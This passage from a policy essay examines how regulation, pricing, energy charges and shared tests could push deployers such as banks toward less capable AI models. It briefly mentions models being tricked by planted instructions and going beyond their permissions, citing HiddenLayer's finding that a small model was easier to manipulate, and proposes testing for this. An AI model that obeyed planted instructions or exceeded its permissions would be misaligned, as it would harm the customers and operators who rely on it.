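Deployers also lose money when a failure damages their reputation. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models whether this pressure leads companies to spend enough on safety. One provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. The model has four stages:

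1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. It bargains with each firm over the price of access.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add.
4. The firms compete for customers.

A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b / s^β

Here s is the total safety training behind the firm's chatbot. The provider's share counts for less because it is less specific to the firm's work. The parameter b sets the cost of failures, β is how quickly more training reduces them, and a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model.

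Tsoy finds that competition generally leads firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, so part of its gain is their loss. According to Tsoy's equations, when the firms' own training determines the level of safety, that level exceeds the profit-maximising one by a factor of

((2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ))^(1/(1 + β))

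where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, is how similar their products are. For ten banks with γ = 0.5 and β = 1, the factor is 2.

But more competitors don't necessarily make chatbots safer. With the same figures and a market of fixed size, a bank with nine competitors would do about two-thirds as much training as a bank with one, because it would have fewer customers to spread the cost over.

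The provider may invest too little in safety training, because the training benefits every firm but the provider recovers only part of that benefit through its fees. The firms would be better off paying for more training, but they don't do so when they bargain separately.

Regulators can raise safety spending through fines, minimum standards for firms, audits of the provider, or subsidies. A fine for each failure increases b. With β = 1, doubling b leads firms to do 41% more training, which cuts failures by 29%. Minimum standards and audits never reduce total training in this model, although weak rules could backfire in an earlier model with a single firm. If the rules are too strict, firms may stop using the language model or the provider may leave the market. Subsidies avoid that problem but cost public money.

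The results have limited bearing on excess capability. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic harm and assumes perfect enforcement. The main analysis has only one provider, so no firm can switch to a less capable model. It also assumes that firms bear the cost of failures themselves, which is more accurate for a bank whose assistant gives wrong answers than for one whose assistant secretly helps a criminal.

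### Rules that depend on the use

The EU's AI Act bases most of a deployer's duties on what an AI system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk, from banned uses to those with little or no risk. Credit scoring that could deny somebody a loan counts as high-risk, but an assistant that answers questions about cards and opening hours almost certainly does not.

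This gives the bank a reason to keep its assistant's job narrow. If it let the assistant decide who gets a loan, it would take on the duties for high-risk systems. But the bank gets no reward for doing the same job with a narrower model, because a credit-scoring system is high-risk whether it runs on a frontier model or a small classifier.

The AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated on 21 October 2026, most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028.

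The Act regulates general-purpose models separately, by placing duties on their providers. The European Commission says that providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control over the model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since August the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. These powers could make a frontier model safer for all its deployers at once, but they don't require the bank to justify choosing one. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois also apply to developers and don't regulate which model a deployer chooses.

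US medical device law also bases its rules on purpose. Software can count as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, and a major change in that purpose can require a new review. A company that sells a model for reading X-rays therefore has a reason to keep its claims narrow. But a provider that makes no medical claims for a general model may avoid these rules even if doctors use it for diagnosis.

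Wang and colleagues support regulating uses rather than models. Task-specific systems that select job applicants, borrowers or tenants raise similar concerns about fairness and transparency, so regulators can write common rules for them. A general model can do the same work, but it can also write children's stories, legal documents and computer code, which carry quite different risks. Regulators who write rules for the model as a whole have to ignore those differences.

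General models are also harder to test. An auditor can check a task-specific system against known answers on the kind of data it will handle. A general model's score on a broad benchmark may be a poor guide to its performance on a particular job, since prompts and further training can change how it behaves. Wang and colleagues add that general models raise new legal problems, such as copyright in their output and help with making weapons, which need different kinds of expertise. Responsibility is also harder to assign when several companies have adapted a model before it harms someone.

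An auditor could therefore check the bank's label-sorting classifier far more thoroughly than the frontier assistant. A fine-tuned assistant that writes its own replies would be closer to the frontier assistant in how thoroughly it could be checked. Wang and colleagues count a general model as general even after fine-tuning for a single prediction task.

### When fine-tuning makes a deployer a provider

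A rule that treats everyone who fine-tunes a model as the maker of a new one can accidentally discourage specialised models. The European Commission called the issue "a difficult question with potentially large economic implications" while drafting its guidelines for general-purpose models, according to PYMNTS.

The European Commission set a high threshold for treating a company that fine-tunes a model as a provider. According to its *General FAQ*, the extra training must use more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. Even then, the company's duties cover only the changes it made.

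An ordinary deployer would stay far below this threshold. If the bank fine-tuned an open-weight model whose developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, it would pass the threshold after about 5 trillion tokens, because each token takes about the same amount of computing in fine-tuning as in the original training. The $150 training run in the earlier cost example would use 30 million tokens, so the bank could repeat it more than 160,000 times before becoming a provider.

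Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's note, points out that the threshold is hard to apply when only the original developer knows how much computing it used, and that regulators will judge significant changes case by case. But the margin is so large that a bank doesn't need an exact figure.

Many specialised models fall outside the definition of a general-purpose model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a general-purpose model must have used more than 10²³ calculations in training and be able to generate language or certain kinds of image or video. The label-sorting classifier doesn't qualify because it generates none of these. A 45-million-parameter model that the bank trained from scratch on a month of its own text would use about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ calculations, or about 1/400,000 of the threshold.

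The definition includes many small general models. A model with 3 billion parameters passes its threshold after about 5.6 trillion training tokens. The duties for general-purpose models therefore don't push deployers from frontier models to small ones, except through the extra rules for models with systemic risk.

A separate rule, Article 25, has more effect on what the bank does with a model. Wang and colleagues cite it as an example of how a deployer can legally become a provider by substantially modifying a system or changing its purpose. The article concerns high-risk systems. If the bank turned a general assistant into a credit-scoring system, it could take on a provider's duties even without fine-tuning. The EU rules therefore do little to discourage specialisation, and do more to discourage repurposing a general model for sensitive work.

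### Limits on size or computing

A government could try to mandate least-capability deployment directly, for example by banning models with more than 100 billion parameters from customer service. Inspectors could easily check compliance. But the rule would also ban harmless uses of large models and allow small models that are more capable than the job requires.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with genetically modified crops. EU rules targeted crops altered by one technique, recombinant DNA, so seed producers instead used chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations. The resulting crops had similar commercial advantages and possibly equal or greater risks. A size limit would likewise give providers an incentive to fit as much ability as possible into 99 billion parameters.

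They would accept technical limits only if rules based on use are impractical, if the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the limit's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. A limit on help with biological weapons might meet these conditions, because punishing somebody after the harm could be too late. A general limit on customer service assistants would probably fail, since rules can already cover what those assistants do.

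The last recommendation is to consider every step that leads to harm, not just the model. A person who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as information. Screening sales of biological materials could stop that person wherever the information came from, whereas moving one bank to a weaker model would leave every other source of help in place. This approach is less useful against cyberattacks, which need no laboratory.

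### Smaller defaults

Laws could also require providers to start new customers on their cheapest model and let them upgrade, or to sell a version that keeps to one subject, such as banking. These duties would fall on providers, which earn far more from frontier models. The EU's existing duties on providers cover areas such as documentation, copyright and systemic risk, and none of those requires providers to make a smaller model the default.

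Some evidence suggests that habit affects which models people use. *Small is Sufficient* (da Silva Barros, Giroire and colleagues, 2025) compared usage and test scores for a wide range of AI tasks and found that models from famous families stayed popular even when better ones existed. For sorting text, many users still chose a version of BERT, an old and small model, even though it scored 30% lower than the best model.

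A default needs to be easy to change, because habit can keep people on a model that is too weak as well as one that is too strong. This limits its effect, since an engineer who has tested several models will override it by changing one line of code. The default therefore mainly affects deployers who never compared models. They may have the most excess capability, but a weak default could also give their customers worse answers without anyone noticing.

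A banking version would raise a different problem, because the provider doesn't know which subjects each bank considers relevant. If the provider built it like the access tiers of late 2026, it would still contain the full model.

### Charging for energy

A charge on energy would raise the price of energy-intensive models without requiring anyone to judge what a task needs. Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell (2023) made a well-known case in *Power Hungry Processing* that general models waste energy on narrow jobs. They measured the energy use of 88 models on ten kinds of task, running 1,000 queries from each data set and repeating the experiment ten times.

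On one set of science questions that required finding an answer in a passage, the most efficient task-specific models produced about 0.3 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per 1,000 queries, while multi-purpose models produced about 10 grams. The relative gap was smaller for summaries, where task-specific models produced 4–10 grams and multi-purpose models produced 20–30.

The type of output explains much of this. A classifier picks from a few labels, while a generative model picks each word from its whole vocabulary. A BERT model trained to find answers produced 0.70 grams per 1,000 queries, less than a third as much as two multi-purpose models of broadly similar size. For summarization, both kinds of model write word by word, so most of the remaining gap came from the multi-purpose models' larger size.

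These measurements are now old, and the test conditions weren't very favourable to either kind of model. The largest multi-purpose model tested had 11 billion parameters. Luccioni and colleagues included the idle power of the other seven GPUs in the machine in their totals. They also ran queries one at a time, whereas a commercial provider processes many together. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that some estimates for larger models were 4 to 20 times too high because they ignored techniques such as processing queries together. The ratio of energy use between specialised and general models may also have changed.

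Companies have since published figures for their own services. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) lists 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query, 0.31 for a median prompt in a Microsoft Research estimate, and 0.24 for a median text prompt to Google's Gemini. It treats them as only roughly comparable because the companies use different definitions and don't fully describe the requests.

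How a model handles a request can affect energy use more than which model it is. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) found that solving problems with step-by-step reasoning used on average 25 times as much energy per response as ordinary conversation, because reasoning produced longer outputs and used more energy per token. An energy charge could therefore lead the bank to switch off reasoning for simple questions, which is also a form of least-capability deployment.

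Model size is a poor basis for such a charge. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared models that scored above 80% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. A correct answer took between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours, depending on the model and hardware. Parameter count was a poor predictor of energy use. Token count was a better one, but ranking models by token count still put 18–24% of pairs in the wrong order, so a tax on tokens would sometimes fall more heavily on the more efficient model.

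da Silva Barros and colleagues estimated what better choices could save worldwide. If everybody using an unnecessarily large model switched to an efficient one for the same task, the energy used to run AI would fall by 27.8%, or 31.9 terawatt-hours in 2025. If everybody used the best-performing model instead, it would rise by 111%. The average quality of results would actually improve by 4% after the switch to efficient models, because some popular models are both larger and worse.

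Their estimate is rough. They measured usage mainly by downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which miss most use of rented frontier models, and they estimated the energy use of many models from their size. The possible saving ranged from 1% to 98% depending on the task, so the average is little help to any one deployer.

The electricity cost and emissions are tiny for the bank. At 0.34 watt-hours each, its 2 million monthly requests use 680 kilowatt-hours, which would cost $68 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Generating that electricity on the Oregon power grid that Luccioni and colleagues used would produce about 200 kilograms of carbon dioxide.

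| Measure | Added monthly cost of the frontier model |
| --- | --- |
| Carbon price of $100 a tonne | $20 |
| Tax that doubles the price of electricity | $68 |
| Charge for all the estimated harm | $510 |
| Charge at which the specialised model breaks even | $12,000 |

Energy taxes would hardly affect what deployers choose, though they may be good climate policy. An energy tax would have to be almost $18 per kilowatt-hour to add $12,000 by itself. Even if each request used 25 times as much energy, doubling the price of electricity would add only $1,700.

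They might not favour specialisation either. If the bank's own GPU drew an average of 300 watts, it would use about 220 kilowatt-hours a month even if few customers wrote in. A small general model on a provider's busy machines could well use less.

### Public buyers and shared tests

Governments can change their own purchases without regulating anyone else. Lu and colleagues advise them to start with the intended use and work out which abilities it requires, such as whether the model must reason, handle several languages or take actions. A purchasing rule could build on this advice by requiring an agency to choose the least capable model that meets its standard, or explain why it didn't.

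Agencies often lack the information to do this. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) report from their experience working with German public bodies that these bodies often choose language models based on media coverage of new models and a preference for domestic providers, and rarely based on systematic tests.

Dalerci and colleagues, who work at the security printing company Bundesdruckerei, built a shared test. They ran 39 models on ten German-language data sets, measuring how well the models summarised documents, answered questions and identified topics. They also assessed invented claims, energy use, political values and the provider's transparency. No model came first on everything, and size alone was a poor predictor of quality. An agency that only needs to label incoming letters could look at just the topic results. Some of the data sets are private, which makes it harder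 for developers to train their models on the answers.

Shared tests matter most for small deployers. Suppose a clinic sends 2,000 messages a month to a frontier model for $20, and a small model would do the same work for $2. If a proper comparison costs $5,000, the clinic would need over 23 years to recover the money. If 1,000 similar clinics shared the cost, each would pay $5 and recover it in the first month.

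Large deployers could share their rare cases. The bank's own test contains too few unusual messages for a precise result. If ten banks pooled 1,000 unusual messages and a model answered 90% correctly, its true accuracy on such messages would probably lie between 88% and 92%. A bank could then choose a smaller model with some confidence, or show that it needs the frontier model.

The main drawback is that a shared test can't cover every deployer's conditions. Wang and colleagues warn that a model's performance depends on its prompts, any further training and the people working with it, so each bank would still need a short test of its own. Providers may also tune their models to a well-known test. And a model that passes on accuracy could still be easy to trick, so the test should include planted instructions, disguised off-topic requests and chances for the model to exceed its permissions.

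### The case against intervening

Less capable models often give worse answers. *Tug of Watts* (2026) found that larger language models scored higher on medical questions but caused more carbon emissions. For a clinic, a few more correct answers could easily be worth the extra energy.

Wrong answers also harm people other than the deployer. Suppose each one costs a bank customer 50 cents in wasted time. If a policy moves the bank from the frontier model to the small one, the 40,000 extra mistakes cost its customers $20,000 a month, while expected harm from crime and other misuse falls by only $505. The bank may ignore both effects when it chooses a model. If it does, a charge that covers only excess capability would push it toward the small model, even though that model does more harm to others.

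The small model saves $18,000 in running costs, which makes it better overall only if each wrong answer costs the bank and its customer less than about 46 cents in total. A bank that counts only its own losses might already be using a model that is too weak.

A policy that favours cheap models could also favour models that are easier to trick, as GPT 5 Nano was in HiddenLayer's tests of planted instructions. For an assistant that can change accounts, a sensible risk charge might be higher on the smaller model. Setting the charge correctly would require incident data that nobody has for ordinary deployments.

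Requiring deployers to prove that they need their model could cost a small deployer more than the model itself. If documenting the choice took 20 hours at $100 an hour, the clinic would spend $2,000 to justify a bill of $240 a year, and it would have to repeat the work when the provider retired the model. A rule that applied only above a million requests a month would exempt the clinic and still cover the bank. But the bank could cite the message about the gym in Portugal to argue that it needed the strongest model available.
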